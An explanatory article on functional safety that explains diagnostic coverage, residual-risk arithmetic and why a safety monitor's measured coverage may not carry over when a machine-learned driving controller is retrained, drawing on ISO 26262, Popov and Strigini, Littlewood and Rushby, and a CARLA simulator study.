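# Safety monitors, detection coverage and residual risk when a learned controller is retrained

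## How functional safety turns detection coverage into residual risk

Functional safety is the part of safety engineering that deals with machines whose safe behaviour depends on electronics and software, such as cars, aircraft, trains, chemical plants and factory robots. Engineers in the field assume that some part of the machine will eventually fail, so they add a second part that detects failures and brings the machine into a safe condition. They then work out how much danger remains. In the simplest calculation, they multiply how often failures occur by the share that the second part misses. If there are a thousand failures a year and the second part misses one in a hundred, ten a year go undetected.

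Engineers developed this multiplication for electronic hardware, where it is well founded. More recently, they have used machine-learned components to control driving and flying, and developers retrain these components often. A detection figure from before retraining may not hold afterwards. To see why, one has to know what the figure originally meant for hardware.

### The parts of the system

In a car that drives itself on motorways, the *controller* is the component that decides what the car does, such as when to brake and how far to steer. A machine-learned controller's behaviour comes from many numerical parameters that a training procedure has adjusted to fit examples. One fixed set of those parameters is a *model version*, so retraining produces a new version even if nothing else in the car changes.

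A *safety monitor* is a separate component that checks for hazardous situations or wrong outputs from the controller and triggers a *protective action*, such as an emergency stop or a handover to a simpler program that pulls the car over. The *operational design domain* is the set of conditions (places, speeds, weather, traffic) that the developers built the system for. *Machine Learning for Safety-Critical Applications* (2025), a report from the US National Academies, describes a system for use only on freeways, in daytime and good weather, with a detector that uses satellite positioning and a camera to check that those conditions hold. If the detector relies on a learned component, it too will make mistakes, and the car may keep driving when it enters fog.

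Standards define *hazard* differently. ISO 26262, the international standard for the electronics of road vehicles, defines it as a "potential source of harm caused by malfunctioning behaviour". Van Eikema Hommes (2016) compared six standards in *Assessment of Safety Standards for Automotive Electronic Control Systems*, a report for the US road-safety regulator, and pointed out that the American military definition is wider because it covers any condition that could lead to an accident, whether or not a part has malfunctioned. The wider definition suits a learned controller better, since the controller can cause an accident even when its hardware and software work as designed. A *hazardous situation* is therefore one that would end in an accident if only the controller acted.

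*Residual risk* is the risk that remains after all protective measures, usually expressed as accidents per hour or per kilometre with the monitor active. It need not be zero, since ISO 26262 defines safety as the "absence of unreasonable risk". Van Eikema Hommes remarked that the standard does not define "unreasonable" any further, though it does give numerical targets for hardware failures.

### The hardware calculation

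IEC 61508, from the International Electrotechnical Commission, is the general standard for safety-related electronics, and ISO 26262 adapts it for road vehicles. Engineers using either standard usually assign each hardware component a constant failure rate. The usual unit is the FIT ("failures in time"), which is one failure in a billion hours of operation.

Some failures are harmless. Of the dangerous ones, built-in checks catch a part: a checksum, for instance, reveals a flipped bit in memory, and the unit restarts or switches itself off. Köhler and Bertsche, in *Cyclisation of Safety Diagnoses*, a paper from Bosch and the University of Stuttgart, set out the definition that engineers use. *Diagnostic coverage* is the share of the dangerous failure rate that the checks detect:

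diagnostic coverage = detected dangerous rate ÷ (detected + undetected dangerous rate)

The rest is the residual rate:

residual rate = dangerous failure rate × (1 − diagnostic coverage)

The hourly figure in ISO 26262 is called the "probabilistic metric for random hardware failures". It is the probability that an uncontrolled dangerous failure happens during the operating life *T*, divided by *T*. With failure rate λ and diagnostic coverage *DC*, this equals (1 − e^(−(1−*DC*)λ*T*)) / *T*. For any likely car lifetime, the exponent is close to zero and the expression is approximately (1 − *DC*)λ. At 500 FIT, 99% coverage and 10,000 hours of operation, the two differ by about one part in 40,000.

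The maximum allowed figure depends on the "automotive safety integrity level", which ISO 26262 uses to grade safety requirements from A, the least strict, to D, the strictest. *Types of Faults and Quantitative Random Hardware Failure Metrics* (2020), a guide from the chip maker Texas Instruments, lists the limits for levels B, C and D.

| Integrity level | Single-point fault metric | Latent fault metric | Hourly target |
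|---|---|---|---|
| B | at least 90% | at least 60% | at most 100 FIT |
| C | at least 97% | at least 80% | at most 100 FIT |
| D | at least 99% | at least 90% | at most 10 FIT |

The *single-point fault metric* is the percentage of the safety-related failure rate due to faults that are harmless or controlled by a check, so that none of them can cause harm by itself. The *latent fault metric* is the corresponding percentage for faults that have no effect on their own and go unnoticed until a second fault occurs. The typical example is a check that has failed without anyone noticing.

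Suppose a steering computer has 500 dangerous failures per billion hours, and each would cause a loss of steering unless a check caught it. With 99% coverage, 5 failures per billion hours remain, half the level D limit of 10. With 97% coverage, 15 remain, one and a half times the limit. The remaining rate triples because it is proportional to the share of failures missed, which rises from 1% to 3%. At 97%, the same computer would still meet both the single-point figure and the hourly target for level C.

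The ratio and the hourly target are separate demands, and a part can do well on one and badly on the other. Texas Instruments' *Summary of ISO 26262 Safety Metrics at Device Level* (2021) has the estimates for a real automotive chip. Its safety-related failure rate is 19.08 FIT and its residual rate 3.67 FIT, comfortably below 10, yet its single-point fault metric is only 80.75%, short even of level B. The chip passes the hourly test because it rarely fails in the first place. (It would also be only one contributor among many, since the targets apply to a whole vehicle function.)

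The 80.75% is an average over three kinds of fault, weighted by how often each occurs. Permanent faults in the silicon make up 8.13 FIT, and the checks handle about 69% of them. Passing disturbances in the silicon add 1.20 FIT, of which the checks handle half. Faults in the package, the casing and its connections, add 9.74 FIT, of which the checks handle about 94%. A coverage figure therefore always depends on the mix of faults, even when the data sheet prints a single number. If every failure of this chip were a passing disturbance, the same checks would score 50%.

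Detection must also come in time. Köhler and Bertsche give the example of power steering, where a loss of assistance might be acceptable for no longer than 100 milliseconds. A check counts towards coverage only if it finds the fault and brings the system into its safe state within that interval. Their difficult case is the battery that powers the steering. Measuring its internal resistance accurately requires a large pulse of current, which the engine start supplies, but there may be no comparable pulse for the rest of the drive. A check can therefore detect battery faults very well and still not count, under the standard, as preventing them.

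### Why the product works for hardware

Physics determines which faults hardware components can have. For example, a resistor can fail open, a capacitor can short, and a memory cell can flip. The list of known faults may have gaps, but rewriting the software doesn't add to it. Engineers know these failure modes from decades of returned parts, and they take the failure rates from handbooks of historical component data.

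Engineers can also cause faults on purpose, by shorting a pin, cutting a line or flipping a bit, and record whether the check responds within the permitted time. If they do this for each kind of fault and weight the results by the failure rates, they get a coverage figure for that hardware with those checks. The figure also applies to the next unit off the production line, because it has the same materials and layout. Which faults occur is mostly independent of which faults the check is good at finding, since a capacitor's wear has no connection with the program that checks for its failure.

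A monitor that compares two sensors can miss a fault that affects both. The vocabulary in ISO's *Road vehicles — Functional safety* (2018) gives the example of a system that compares two temperature sensors and goes to a safe state if they differ by 5 °C or more. If one cause makes both sensors drift together, the difference stays small and the system doesn't detect the fault. Hardware engineers analyze such shared causes separately instead of assuming they won't occur.

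### Why software gets no failure rate

All of this concerns *random* hardware failures, which come from wear and chance. The standards treat *systematic* failures differently. These come from a mistake in design, development or manufacturing that is present in every copy of the product. All software failures are systematic. Texas Instruments gives the example of a car whose specification calls for square wheels. The wheels have not worn out, and they would pass a check against the specification.

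In general, only the IEC 61508 targets for random hardware failures can be demonstrated numerically. The IEC explained why in a 2005 text, reproduced in *What Does Software Safety Integrity Mean* by the automation company Omron. Statistics can describe the failures that occur as hardware degrades, but software does not degrade, and it was not widely accepted that conventional reliability analysis applies to design mistakes. For software, assessors therefore judge the quality of the methods instead. Van Eikema Hommes reported that the airborne-software standard DO-178C similarly advises against using software reliability metrics in safety assessments.

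For software, ISO 26262 relies on rigorous development and does not require anyone to measure how often the program fails. Salay and Czarnecki (2018), in *Using Machine Learning Safely in Automotive Software*, summarised this approach as the principle that enough rigour in development reduces the residual risk from software failure to an acceptable level. They counted 83 methods in the standard that serve this end, including coding rules, design reviews and several types of test. The standard recommends more of these methods, and recommends them more strongly, at higher integrity levels.

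A program with a mistake in it fails every time the triggering input occurs, and never otherwise, so its failure rate depends on how often that input occurs. An observer could measure this rate, but it applies only to that program in that use and has to be measured again if either changes. In *What do we know about software reliability?*, a contribution to a mailing list of safety engineers, Ladkin (2020) called the subject controversial and said that IEC 61508 deliberately leaves out probabilities of systematic failure. The standard instead uses "systematic capability", a qualitative grade of how suitable a component is for a safety function of a given level.

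That position is likely to outlast the current edition of the standard, which dates from 2010. The 61508 Association's *Standards Development* gives early 2027 as the date for the next edition, and the IEC summary of changes to the software part still uses the term "systematic capability". The summary also lists new requirements on regression testing, which means rerunning old tests after a change.

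In a self-driving car, the 99% and 10 FIT targets apply to hardware faults, such as burnt-out transistors and flipped bits, in the computer that runs the neural network. They don't measure whether the network recognises pedestrians, so a car could comfortably meet both targets and still hit someone its network failed to recognise.

### Functions that are inadequate without being broken

Van Eikema Hommes gives an example from before self-driving cars were common. A driver leaves the highway on a sharply curved exit ramp with adaptive cruise control switched on. Because the radar points straight ahead, the system may fail to slow down for the vehicle in front. The radar, wiring and software all work, but the function is not good enough for the curve.

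ISO 21448 is the standard for this kind of danger. It defines "safety of the intended functionality" as the absence of unreasonable risk from a function that falls short, or from misuse that the maker could have foreseen. Developers who follow it search for scenarios in which the function's limits lead to a hazard. Once somebody has thought of the curved ramp, it is a known unsafe scenario, and the developers can improve the sensor, restrict the operational design domain or add a monitor. They also test the function and study its conditions of use to find unsafe scenarios that nobody has thought of yet, but they can never show that none remain.

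ISO 21448 also calls for a numerical acceptance criterion for each hazard. It has no table of values comparable to the 10 FIT, so developers must derive the number for their own system and then argue that they have met it. Salay and Czarnecki added that the draft at the time dealt with performance limits at the level of the vehicle and its scenarios, and had no requirements for developing the software itself. The standard therefore brings back numerical targets, but without the fixed list of faults that made the hardware numbers trustworthy.

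### What a learned component changes

*An Analysis of ISO 26262* (Salay, Queiroz and Czarnecki, 2017) treats the failures of a learned component roughly like those of ordinary software, because whatever went wrong in training, the result is an incorrect output for some input. On that reading, a neural network's errors are systematic failures. The standard's remedy for such failures is to check the program rigorously against its specification, which is a problem for a learned component because it has no specification in the required sense.

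A learned component is specified largely by examples. Developers can require it to "identify pedestrians", but nobody can write rules that separate every pedestrian from every non-pedestrian. They can write partial rules. For example, Salay and colleagues suggested that a pedestrian must be less than nine feet tall, which would help filter out some false detections. The rest of the specification comes from data, and the National Academies say such a specification "will always be incomplete" because nobody can collect every combination of inputs.

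Salay and Czarnecki estimated the loss by weighting the verification and testing methods in ISO 26262 by how strongly the standard recommends them, then calculating what share would remain usable. Without a specification, about half of the methods in each group remained usable. With a specification but a model that nobody can interpret, 97% of the testing methods remained usable, but only 26% of the verification methods did. Perception networks usually have both problems. The scores depend on two researchers' judgement of each method, so the exact percentages deserve little weight. But the large loss in verification is hard to dispute, because a reviewer cannot read through a network's parameters the way they would read code.

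Developers cannot treat retraining as a rare event. New kinds of vehicle appear on the road, cities change their signs, and a model that has never seen them will handle them badly, so leaving a model frozen is also a safety risk. The National Academies regard a continuing loop of detecting novelties, collecting data and retraining as a requirement for any system in an open world.

When programmers change conventional software, they can list the lines they changed and reason about what those lines affect. Retraining may change all of a controller's parameters at once, with no record of which behaviours are different. As Salay and colleagues explained, training searches for a good solution among many and can reach a different one even when the data are the same. The old and new solutions may differ greatly in internal structure, which makes it difficult to reuse parts of an earlier safety assessment.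 They may also behave much alike, as Salay and colleagues acknowledged. Retraining therefore removes the usual grounds for believing that safety-relevant behaviour is unchanged, but doesn't prove that it has changed, so someone has to measure it.

Training yields an estimated error rate, which conventional programming does not. This rate is not a good substitute for a hardware failure rate because it is an average over test data, in which safety-critical cases are often rare. It also does not distinguish a mistake about a distant billboard from a mistake about a child on the road.

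### Three meanings of coverage

The word "coverage" has three uses in this field, and confusion between them is easy, since all three come as percentages.

Diagnostic coverage is the hardware quantity: the detected share of a dangerous failure rate. *Monitor coverage* is the probability that the safety monitor averts the accident, given that a hazardous situation has arisen. It concerns the outcome on the road. A monitor that recognises the danger and brakes half a second too late has detected something and averted nothing, much like the battery check that comes after the steering has gone. With monitor coverage, the old product takes a new form:

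accident rate = rate of hazardous situations × (1 − monitor coverage)

As an invented example, if a controller gets into a hazardous situation once in 10,000 kilometres and the monitor averts 99% of the accidents, one accident per million kilometres remains. If the monitor averts 97%, the rate is one per 333,000 kilometres.

*Test coverage* measures how much of something a set of tests has exercised. The vocabulary of ISO 26262 includes branch coverage, the percentage of branches in a program's control flow that a test executes. This is informative for conventional code because an unexecuted branch may hide a mistake. It can be almost uninformative for a neural network, because many networks perform the same sequence of arithmetic on every image, so a single photograph may exercise every branch. Researchers have proposed substitutes that count the network's internal states, or the combinations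 of weather, road and traffic in the test set. These can help find mistakes, but none of them measures the probability that a monitor will act in time. A monitor can miss half of the dangers even when the test set has 100% test coverage.

Residual risk on the road depends on only one of the three, monitor coverage. Like the chip's 80.75%, monitor coverage is a weighted average, but over hazardous situations such as braking late behind a lorry, drifting out of a lane or overlooking a cyclist at dusk. The relative frequencies of these situations are the *hazard mix*. A software update does not change the chip's weights, which depend on silicon and packaging, but retraining the car's controller may change the hazard mix, because the controller partly determines how often each situation occurs.

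## Why a monitor's coverage depends on the controller it watches

A monitor's coverage, the share of hazardous situations it catches, depends on the controller it is paired with, so a measurement made with one version of a controller may not hold after retraining. Terrosi, Strigini and Bondavalli (2022) found this effect in a driving simulator and reported it in *Impact of Machine Learning on Safety Monitors*. They described as "illusory" the plan of measuring coverage once, in extensive simulation, and then estimating only the rate of hazardous situations for each new model version and multiplying it by the share that the monitor misses. Developers would like to do this because it takes much less testing than counting accidents, which are far rarer than hazardous situations. The theory behind the warning is older than today's learned controllers and applies to any software that checks other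 software.

### A primary component and its checker

In *Assessing asymmetric fault-tolerant software*, Popov and Strigini (2010) studied systems in which a "primary" component does the work and a "checker" looks for errors in its output. In a self-driving car, these are the controller and the monitor. Engineers had argued for decades about a different design, in which two or more complete versions of a program run side by side, because experiments had shown that separately written versions do not fail independently. Checkers had not received the same scrutiny, and most engineers regarded them as good practice. Popov and Strigini applied the mathematics used for multi-version programs to checkers and found that a checker and its primary cannot be assumed to fail independently either.

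Their toy example is a program that must calculate the sine of a number *x* to within 5%. One possible checker applies two tests: the result must not be greater than 1, and it must not exceed *x* by more than a small margin. For *x* = 1, the right answer is about 0.84. Suppose one faulty program returns 1.3 and another returns 0.3. The checker catches the first error because 1.3 is greater than 1, but it misses the second because 0.3 passes both tests. We therefore can't say how good the checker is at *x* = 1 without knowing which wrong result the program gives.

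In the general model, each occasion on which the primary has to produce an output is a *demand*, written *x*. The environment determines how often each demand occurs, and Q(*x*) is its probability. A particular program either fails on a given demand or doesn't, but the assessor does not know which faults the program contains. Popov and Strigini therefore treat it as a random draw from all the programs that the development process might have produced. (This suits machine learning rather well, because training runs vary too.) They write θ(*x*) for the probability that a program drawn in this way fails on demand *x*. If *c*(*x*) is the share of those failures that the checker catches, then

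probability that the primary fails = Σ Q(*x*) θ(*x*)

probability of an undetected failure = Σ Q(*x*) θ(*x*) (1 − *c*(*x*))

where Σ means adding up over all demands. Coverage is 1 minus the second quantity divided by the first. The primary affects it twice, because θ(*x*) determines how much weight each demand gets and because *c*(*x*) depends on what the wrong outputs look like.

When coverage is measured separately for groups of demands and then averaged, the correct weights are each group's share of hazardous situations, but testers commonly weight by how often each group occurs in operation. Suppose a car drives 90% of its distance on motorways and 10% in cities, and the monitor averts 99% of the accidents that would otherwise happen on motorways but only 60% of those in cities. Weighted by distance, coverage is 95.1%. But if city driving is harder for the controller, so that 20 of every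 100 hazardous situations arise on motorways and 80 in cities, the monitor averts 19.8 accidents on motorways and 48 in cities, and coverage is 67.8%. The tester would expect about 5 accidents per 100 hazardous situations, but there would be about 32.

In Popov and Strigini's notation, the difference is a covariance, a measure of whether the demands that are hard for the primary are also the ones on which the checker does well:

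probability of an undetected failure = probability that the primary fails × (1 − average *c*) − covariance of θ and *c*

Here "average *c*" is the average weighted by demands. In the city example the covariance is negative, so the tester's figure is too optimistic. If the monitor were best where the controller is worst, the figure would be too pessimistic. Since nobody usually knows the covariance's sign, the figure cannot serve as a bound.

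Popov and Strigini concluded that engineers cannot assess a primary and its checker separately and then combine the results. They wrote that a checker's coverage "cannot even be defined without assuming a primary" or a distribution of primaries. When the faults or the demands change, coverage can in principle move to any value between 0 and 1, though they thought the extremes unlikely. Even repairing the primary can make the whole system worse, because a programmer might remove a bug whose effects the checker always caught and, in doing so, introduce another that the checker cannot detect.

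### The effect of the hazard mix in numbers

The same result takes a simpler form if hazardous situations fall into a handful of classes. Call the classes *k* = 1, 2, 3 and so on. Let rₖ be the rate at which the controller gets into situations of class *k*, and let cₖ be the share of them in which the monitor averts the accident. Of the rₖ situations in a class, rₖ(1 − cₖ) end in an accident, so adding up the classes gives

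accident rate = Σ rₖ(1 − cₖ)

The total rate of hazardous situations is Σ rₖ, and the monitor averts Σ rₖcₖ accidents. Overall coverage is the ratio of the two:

overall coverage = Σ rₖcₖ ÷ Σ rₖ

Overall coverage is an average of the class coverages, weighted by the controller's own hazard rates. Multiplying the total hazard rate by (1 − overall coverage) therefore gives Σ rₖ(1 − cₖ) again. This product is exact for the model version on which the coverage was measured, but it can be wrong if the coverage comes from one version and the hazard rate from another.

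A hypothetical monitor averts 95% of accidents in class A and 20% in class B. Class A might be collisions with a slower vehicle ahead, and class B collisions with a cyclist coming from the side. A developer retrains the controller without changing the monitor.

| Per million kilometres | Version 1 | Version 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Class A situations | 90 | 20 |
| Class B situations | 10 | 20 |
| Class A accidents (5% of situations) | 4.5 | 1 |
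| Class B accidents (80% of situations) | 8 | 16 |
| All accidents | 12.5 | 17 |
| Overall coverage | 87.5% | 57.5% |

On its own, version 2 drives much better, getting into 40 hazardous situations instead of 100. With the monitor active, though, it has 36% more accidents. A developer who reused the old coverage of 87.5% would predict 5 accidents (40 × 0.125), but there would be 17.

This is because each class B situation adds 0.8 accidents, sixteen times as many as the 0.05 added by each class A situation. The retraining removed 70 class A situations, preventing 3.5 accidents, but added 10 class B situations, causing 8. A count of hazardous situations hides this because it gives every situation the same weight. If the developers choose between model versions by that count, they will reward the controller for learning to avoid situations that the monitor was handling anyway.

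### When an old figure can be carried over

The coverage figure stays correct if the rates of all the classes change by the same factor and coverage within each class stays the same. If version 2 had produced 36 class A situations and 4 class B situations, the mix would still be nine to one, coverage would still be 87.5%, and the prediction of 5 accidents would be right.

Popov and Strigini give a hardware example in which there is good reason to expect measured coverage to apply in ordinary use. Cosmic rays occasionally flip bits in a computer, but too rarely for a convenient experiment. Engineers can expose the computer to more intense radiation, with the same mix of particles and the same spatial distribution, and measure how often its checks catch the resulting errors. Faults arrive faster, but there is no reason for their proportions to change, so coverage should be the same. The argument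 fails if the radiation is so intense that a second fault arrives while the system is still dealing with the first, because the mix of faults is then no longer the natural one. Engineers can check whether this happens.

No comparable argument exists for design faults. A developer might deliberately corrupt the controller to produce many hazardous situations for the monitor, but the monitor's chance of handling a planted error may be unrelated to its chance of handling a real one. Popov and Strigini added that such tests may even rank competing products wrongly, since the best product can have the worst set of artificially damaged copies. They still considered planted faults useful for finding mistakes in a checker.

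A weaker condition is enough if the developer only wants to know that the vehicle has not become more dangerous. If no class rate rises and no class coverage falls, no term in Σ rₖ(1 − cₖ) can grow, so the accident rate cannot rise. Suppose version 2 had cut class A from 90 to 20 and left class B at 10. There would be 9 accidents instead of 12.5, even though overall coverage would have dropped from 87.5% to 70%. A fall in coverage may therefore mean only that the controller has learned to avoid the cases the monitor catches easily, so it is not by itself a sign of danger. Reusing the old coverage of 87.5% would still be a mistake, because it would predict 3.75 accidents instead of 9.

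It is hard to show that no class rate has risen. In 100,000 kilometres, a tester would expect one class B situation from version 1 and two from version 2, far too few to tell the two rates apart. A thorough tester would need to focus most on the rare classes with poor coverage, for which the total count of hazardous situations is almost no help.

Popov and Strigini gave a stricter condition for single demands. A change to a component is certain to help only if it corrects the output on at least one demand where the component used to fail and causes no new failures on other demands. Strictly, the remaining wrong outputs must also stay the same. If a program that used to return 1.3 for the sine of 1 now returns 0.3, it has not failed on a new demand, but the checker can no longer detect the failure. Retraining does not guarantee that a change will meet these conditions.

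If the monitor averts at least a share *m* of the accidents in every class, the accident rate is at most the total hazard rate times (1 − *m*), whatever the mix of classes. In the example, *m* is 20%, so version 2 can have at most 40 × 0.8 = 32 accidents per million kilometres, and the true figure is 17. Because the bound does not use the mix, it can be far above the true rate. For version 1 it is 80, against a true figure of 12.5. The bound also requires a complete list of classes, because retraining could produce an unlisted kind of hazardous situation for which the monitor's coverage is zero.

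### Why the coverage of a class can change

So far, the coverage of each class has stayed fixed and only the rates have changed. In practice, retraining can change both, because a class such as "closing in on a slower vehicle" includes some situations that a monitor can easily detect and others that it has almost no chance of detecting.

Terrosi and colleagues built a monitor that used a lidar, a sensor that measures distances with laser light, to track objects across two consecutive measurements and estimate how fast the car was approaching them. The monitor then calculated whether to brake from the relative speed and the braking distance. In their tests, they enabled emergency braking for the last two seconds before a crash. They based this interval on the car's top speed of 50 km/h, the time needed to detect the hazard, and the distance needed to brake.

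The warning a monitor must give depends on how fast the controller drives. To stop before a stationary obstacle, a car travelling at speed *v* needs warning equal to the monitor's reaction time plus *v*/(2*a*) seconds, where *a* is the car's deceleration. Warning here means the time to impact if the car kept its speed. Assume a reaction time of half a second and hard braking at 7 metres per second squared. At 50 km/h, the car needs about 1.5 seconds, so two seconds of warning are enough. At 80 km/h, it needs about 2.1 seconds, and with two seconds of warning it would hit the obstacle at roughly 19 km/h. That crash is much milder than one without braking, but it still counts as an accident when calculating the monitor's coverage.

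If a retrained controller drives faster on open roads, follows more closely, or waits longer before steering around an obstacle, the monitor has less time to respond in situations that still carry the same label. Its coverage for a class of situations may then fall from 95%, even though the monitor is unchanged. Coverage may also rise if the new controller drives more cautiously.

Engineers can respond by splitting the classes more finely, for instance by speed and time to impact. If they continue far enough, each class becomes a single case, as in Popov and Strigini's model, where the monitor either succeeds or fails and coverage is always 0 or 1. A figure such as 95% is a weighted average over these cases, and the controller influences the weights. Coverage within a finer class is more likely to stay the same after retraining, but each class contains fewer observed events, so the estimates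 are less certain.

### A bound that ignores the hazard mix

Littlewood and Rushby (2012), in *Reasoning About The Reliability Of Diverse Two-Channel Systems*, found a way around the problem for some systems. One of the two researchers had helped to assess the protection system of Sizewell B, a British nuclear power station. The reactor has two systems that can each shut it down. The primary one has about 100,000 lines of software, too many for anyone to claim that it has no faults, so it was required to fail on no more than one demand in a thousand. The secondary system is hard-wired and much simpler, so its engineers might plausibly claim that it has no design faults.

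Littlewood and Rushby proposed attaching a probability to that claim. They call a component *perfect* if it never fails in a way that matters for safety, however long it operates. The assessor estimates how likely the simple component is to be imperfect, rather than how often it fails.

They derived the bound for two shutdown systems and then extended it to a monitor that watches a working component. In the monitored case, let *f* be the rate at which the controller gets into hazardous situations and *q* the probability that the monitor is imperfect. An accident requires that the controller creates a hazardous situation and that the monitor doesn't deal with it. A perfect monitor always deals with it, so an accident also requires that the monitor is imperfect. Littlewood and Rushby then assume the worst, namely that an imperfect monitor is of no use whatsoever and misses every hazardous situation.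 This gives

accident rate ≤ *f* × *q*

Multiplying is valid here because whether the monitor is imperfect does not vary from one occasion to the next. Once *f* and *q* are known, learning that the monitor is imperfect does not change the chance that the controller gets into trouble in the next minute. This independence does not hold for two complex components that both fail occasionally. A demand that defeats one is likely to be hard, and therefore more likely to defeat the other, so the calculation again needs a covariance that nobody knows.

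The bound does not depend on the hazard mix because it treats all classes alike. Either coverage is 100% for every class, or the calculation sets it to zero for every class. If version 2 gets into 40 hazardous situations per million kilometres and the monitor has a one in a thousand chance of being imperfect, the bound is 0.04 accidents per million kilometres. The bound would be the same if all 40 situations were class A or all 40 were class B. After retraining, the developer would have to estimate *f* again, but not the mix.

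Nobody would observe the 0.04 on the road, because all the cars carry the same monitor. If the monitor is perfect, these accidents never happen, and if it isn't, their rate could be anything up to 40. The 0.04 is an average of these two possibilities, weighted by the probability that the monitor is imperfect. Littlewood and Rushby acknowledged that this probability is harder to interpret as a frequency than a failure rate is. They suggested thinking of the monitor as a random selection from all the programs that the same kind of development might have produced.

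### Uncertain beliefs about both parts

Assessors are uncertain about *f* and *q*, and their beliefs about the two may be connected. For example, if a controller fails in testing, assessors may also trust the monitor less because they suspect that the developers misunderstood the requirements.

When *f* and *q* tend to be high or low together, multiplying their averages gives too small a result. This is easiest to see for a shutdown system, where *f* is a probability of failure per demand. Suppose assessors think the project is equally likely to have gone well, with *f* = 0.001 and *q* = 0.01, or badly, with *f* = 0.003 and *q* = 0.03. The averages are 0.002 and 0.02, and their product is 4 in 100,000. But the product of *f* and *q* is 1 in 100,000 if the project went well and 9 in 100,000 if it went badly, so the correct average is 5 in 100,000.

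Littlewood and Rushby's solution was to put all such shared doubts into a third number, *s*, the probability that some common mistake has spoiled both parts. They assume that the system is then certain to fail. The bound becomes

probability of system failure ≤ *s* + (1 − *s*) × *f* × *q*

where *f* and *q* are now the assessors' average estimates on the supposition that there is no such mistake. With the values they considered plausible for a well-made shutdown system, *s* = 10⁻⁵, *f* = 10⁻³ and *q* = 10⁻², the result is about 2 × 10⁻⁵. Half of that comes from *s*. Improving both parts to 10⁻⁴ would shrink the product to 10⁻⁸, but the total would remain at about 10⁻⁵. British assessors commonly refuse to accept any claim below 10⁻⁴ or 10⁻⁵, and Littlewood and Rushby interpreted these limits as an allowance for doubts of this kind.

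They also reported an alternative by Littlewood and Povyakalo that avoids the third number. If assessors are 95% confident that *f* is below 10⁻⁴ and 90% confident that *q* is below 10⁻⁴, they can be at least 85% confident that the system's failure probability is below 10⁻⁸. The method multiplies the two bounds and adds the two doubts, 5% and 10%. It works however the two beliefs depend on each other, but it gives no further information about the remaining doubt of up to 15%.

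For a monitor and the component it watches, Littlewood and Rushby added a rate for failures in equipment that both rely on, such as a sensor. They expected good design to keep this rate low. They also argued that beliefs about the two parts are more likely to be independent in this case, because a complex working component has little in common with a direct check of a safety property.

### Which monitors could be perfect

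This bound does not help with the monitor in the worked example. That monitor misses 5% of class A, so it is known to be imperfect, *q* is 1, and the bound allows all 40 hazardous situations of version 2 to end in accidents. Littlewood and Rushby held that if final testing reveals a single failure, developers can no longer claim that the component is perfect and must replace it. Developers therefore cannot make that claim for a monitor with a measured coverage of, say, 99%, because it has already missed some hazardous situations.

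A candidate would be a very small program that checks a precisely stated property, with a formal proof that it does so correctly. Littlewood and Rushby considered probabilities of imperfection between 10⁻² and 10⁻⁴ credible for suitable software, though they admitted nobody had experience in assessing such numbers. A proof doesn't bring the probability to zero. An earlier draft of the same work, *Reasoning about the Reliability Of Diverse Two-Channel Systems* (Littlewood and Rushby, 2010), lists the ways a proof can mislead: the formal statement of the requirements may be inconsistent or wrong, the proof may cover a design that differs from the running program, and the proof software may have errors. Littlewood and Rushby thought wrong formal statements were generally the greatest danger.

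False alarms also limit a monitor's usefulness. An unnecessary emergency stop can happen at any moment, not only when the controller has made a mistake, so a low hazard rate does not make such stops rarer. A monitor with a one in a thousand chance of being imperfect would already be very useful against missed hazards, but Littlewood and Rushby said that the chance might need to be one in a million for false alarms, unless their consequences are mild or testing has shown that they are rare. The consequences may not be mild on a motorway, where another vehicle can hit the braking car from behind. Terrosi and colleagues pointed out that the risk also depends on the controller, which might learn bold manoeuvres that would be safe if the monitor did not interrupt them with a sudden stop.

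The most serious limit concerns which property the monitor checks. American Airlines Flight 903, an Airbus A300, stalled repeatedly in May 1997. A monitor on board was designed on the assumption that the aircraft could not roll faster than 40 degrees per second, so any higher reading would indicate a fault in its data connection. The aircraft did roll that fast, and the monitor triggered a reset that blanked the pilots' instrument displays while they were trying to recover. The monitor had worked as specified, so it had not failed in Littlewood and Rushby's sense.

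They therefore separated a monitor's perfection from the *fidelity* of the property it checks, which is how well that property matches the danger it stands for. Fidelity varies from one situation to the next, so assessors have to measure it as a reliability. This concedes a lot for a retrained controller, because the monitor's coverage again depends on the mix of hazards the controller creates. A monitor that checks the gap to the vehicle ahead may have perfect software and still do nothing about a cyclist coming from the side. If the new version has more trouble with cyclists, the accident rate rises even though the proof of the monitor's perfection is still valid.

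Engineers who design monitors for learned controllers try to keep the critical part simple. The architecture in *Towards Identifying and closing Gaps in Assurance of autonomous Road vehicleS* (2020) monitors both the vehicle and its surroundings to reduce how much developers must trust learned components. An example in *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021) allows machine learning in one of the monitor's sensors but not in its guards, which check whether the vehicle is leaving its permitted limits, because learned guards might be impossible to verify. This makes it plausible that the guards are perfect, but they still cannot react to a pedestrian that the learned sensor fails to detect.

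*What, Indeed, is an Achievable Provable Guarantee for Learning-Enabled Safety Critical Systems* (2023) considers a neural network unlikely to be perfect in this sense, given how many ways there are to construct inputs that fool one. It recommends running the network alongside a monitor. For tasks without a clear specification, it proposes a monitor that compares each new input with regions around known data points and estimates a probability of error. This estimate is a reliability, so Littlewood and Rushby's bound does not apply to it.

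The bound is most useful for narrow properties that a machine can measure directly. A program that cuts the power whenever a delivery robot exceeds walking pace needs a speed sensor and a few lines of code, and retraining the robot's controller changes neither the limit nor the check. A monitor that has to prevent every collision in a city must recognise people and vehicles and predict their movements, which takes software about as complex as the controller.

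## A driving-simulator experiment on training and monitor coverage

In theory, training a controller can lower the coverage of the monitor that watches it. Terrosi and colleagues knew of no study that had checked whether this happens in practice, so they ran one. They trained a controller to drive a simulated car in a city, saved five versions of it during training, and tested each with the same monitor. In the lightest traffic, the last version crashed less than a third as often as the first without the monitor, but the monitor averted only 57% of its crashes, compared with 76% of the first version's.

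### The car, the monitor and the trips

The experiment used CARLA, an open-source simulator that reproduces city streets, traffic and sensors for training and testing self-driving cars. Terrosi and colleagues trained the controller by *reinforcement learning*, in which a program tries out actions and adjusts its parameters to earn more of a numerical reward. The controller was "end-to-end", meaning that a single neural network handled everything from perceiving the street to moving the car. Many self-driving cars instead have separate modules for perception and planning, which a monitor can check individually. With a single network, the monitor can check only what the car does.

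The monitor is the lidar braking program described earlier. It has no learned parts, and the controller does not use the lidar. Terrosi and colleagues based some of the monitor on an obstacle-detection project from GitHub, and they simplified the simulated lidar because a realistic one took too much computing. Commercial monitors may therefore perform quite differently.

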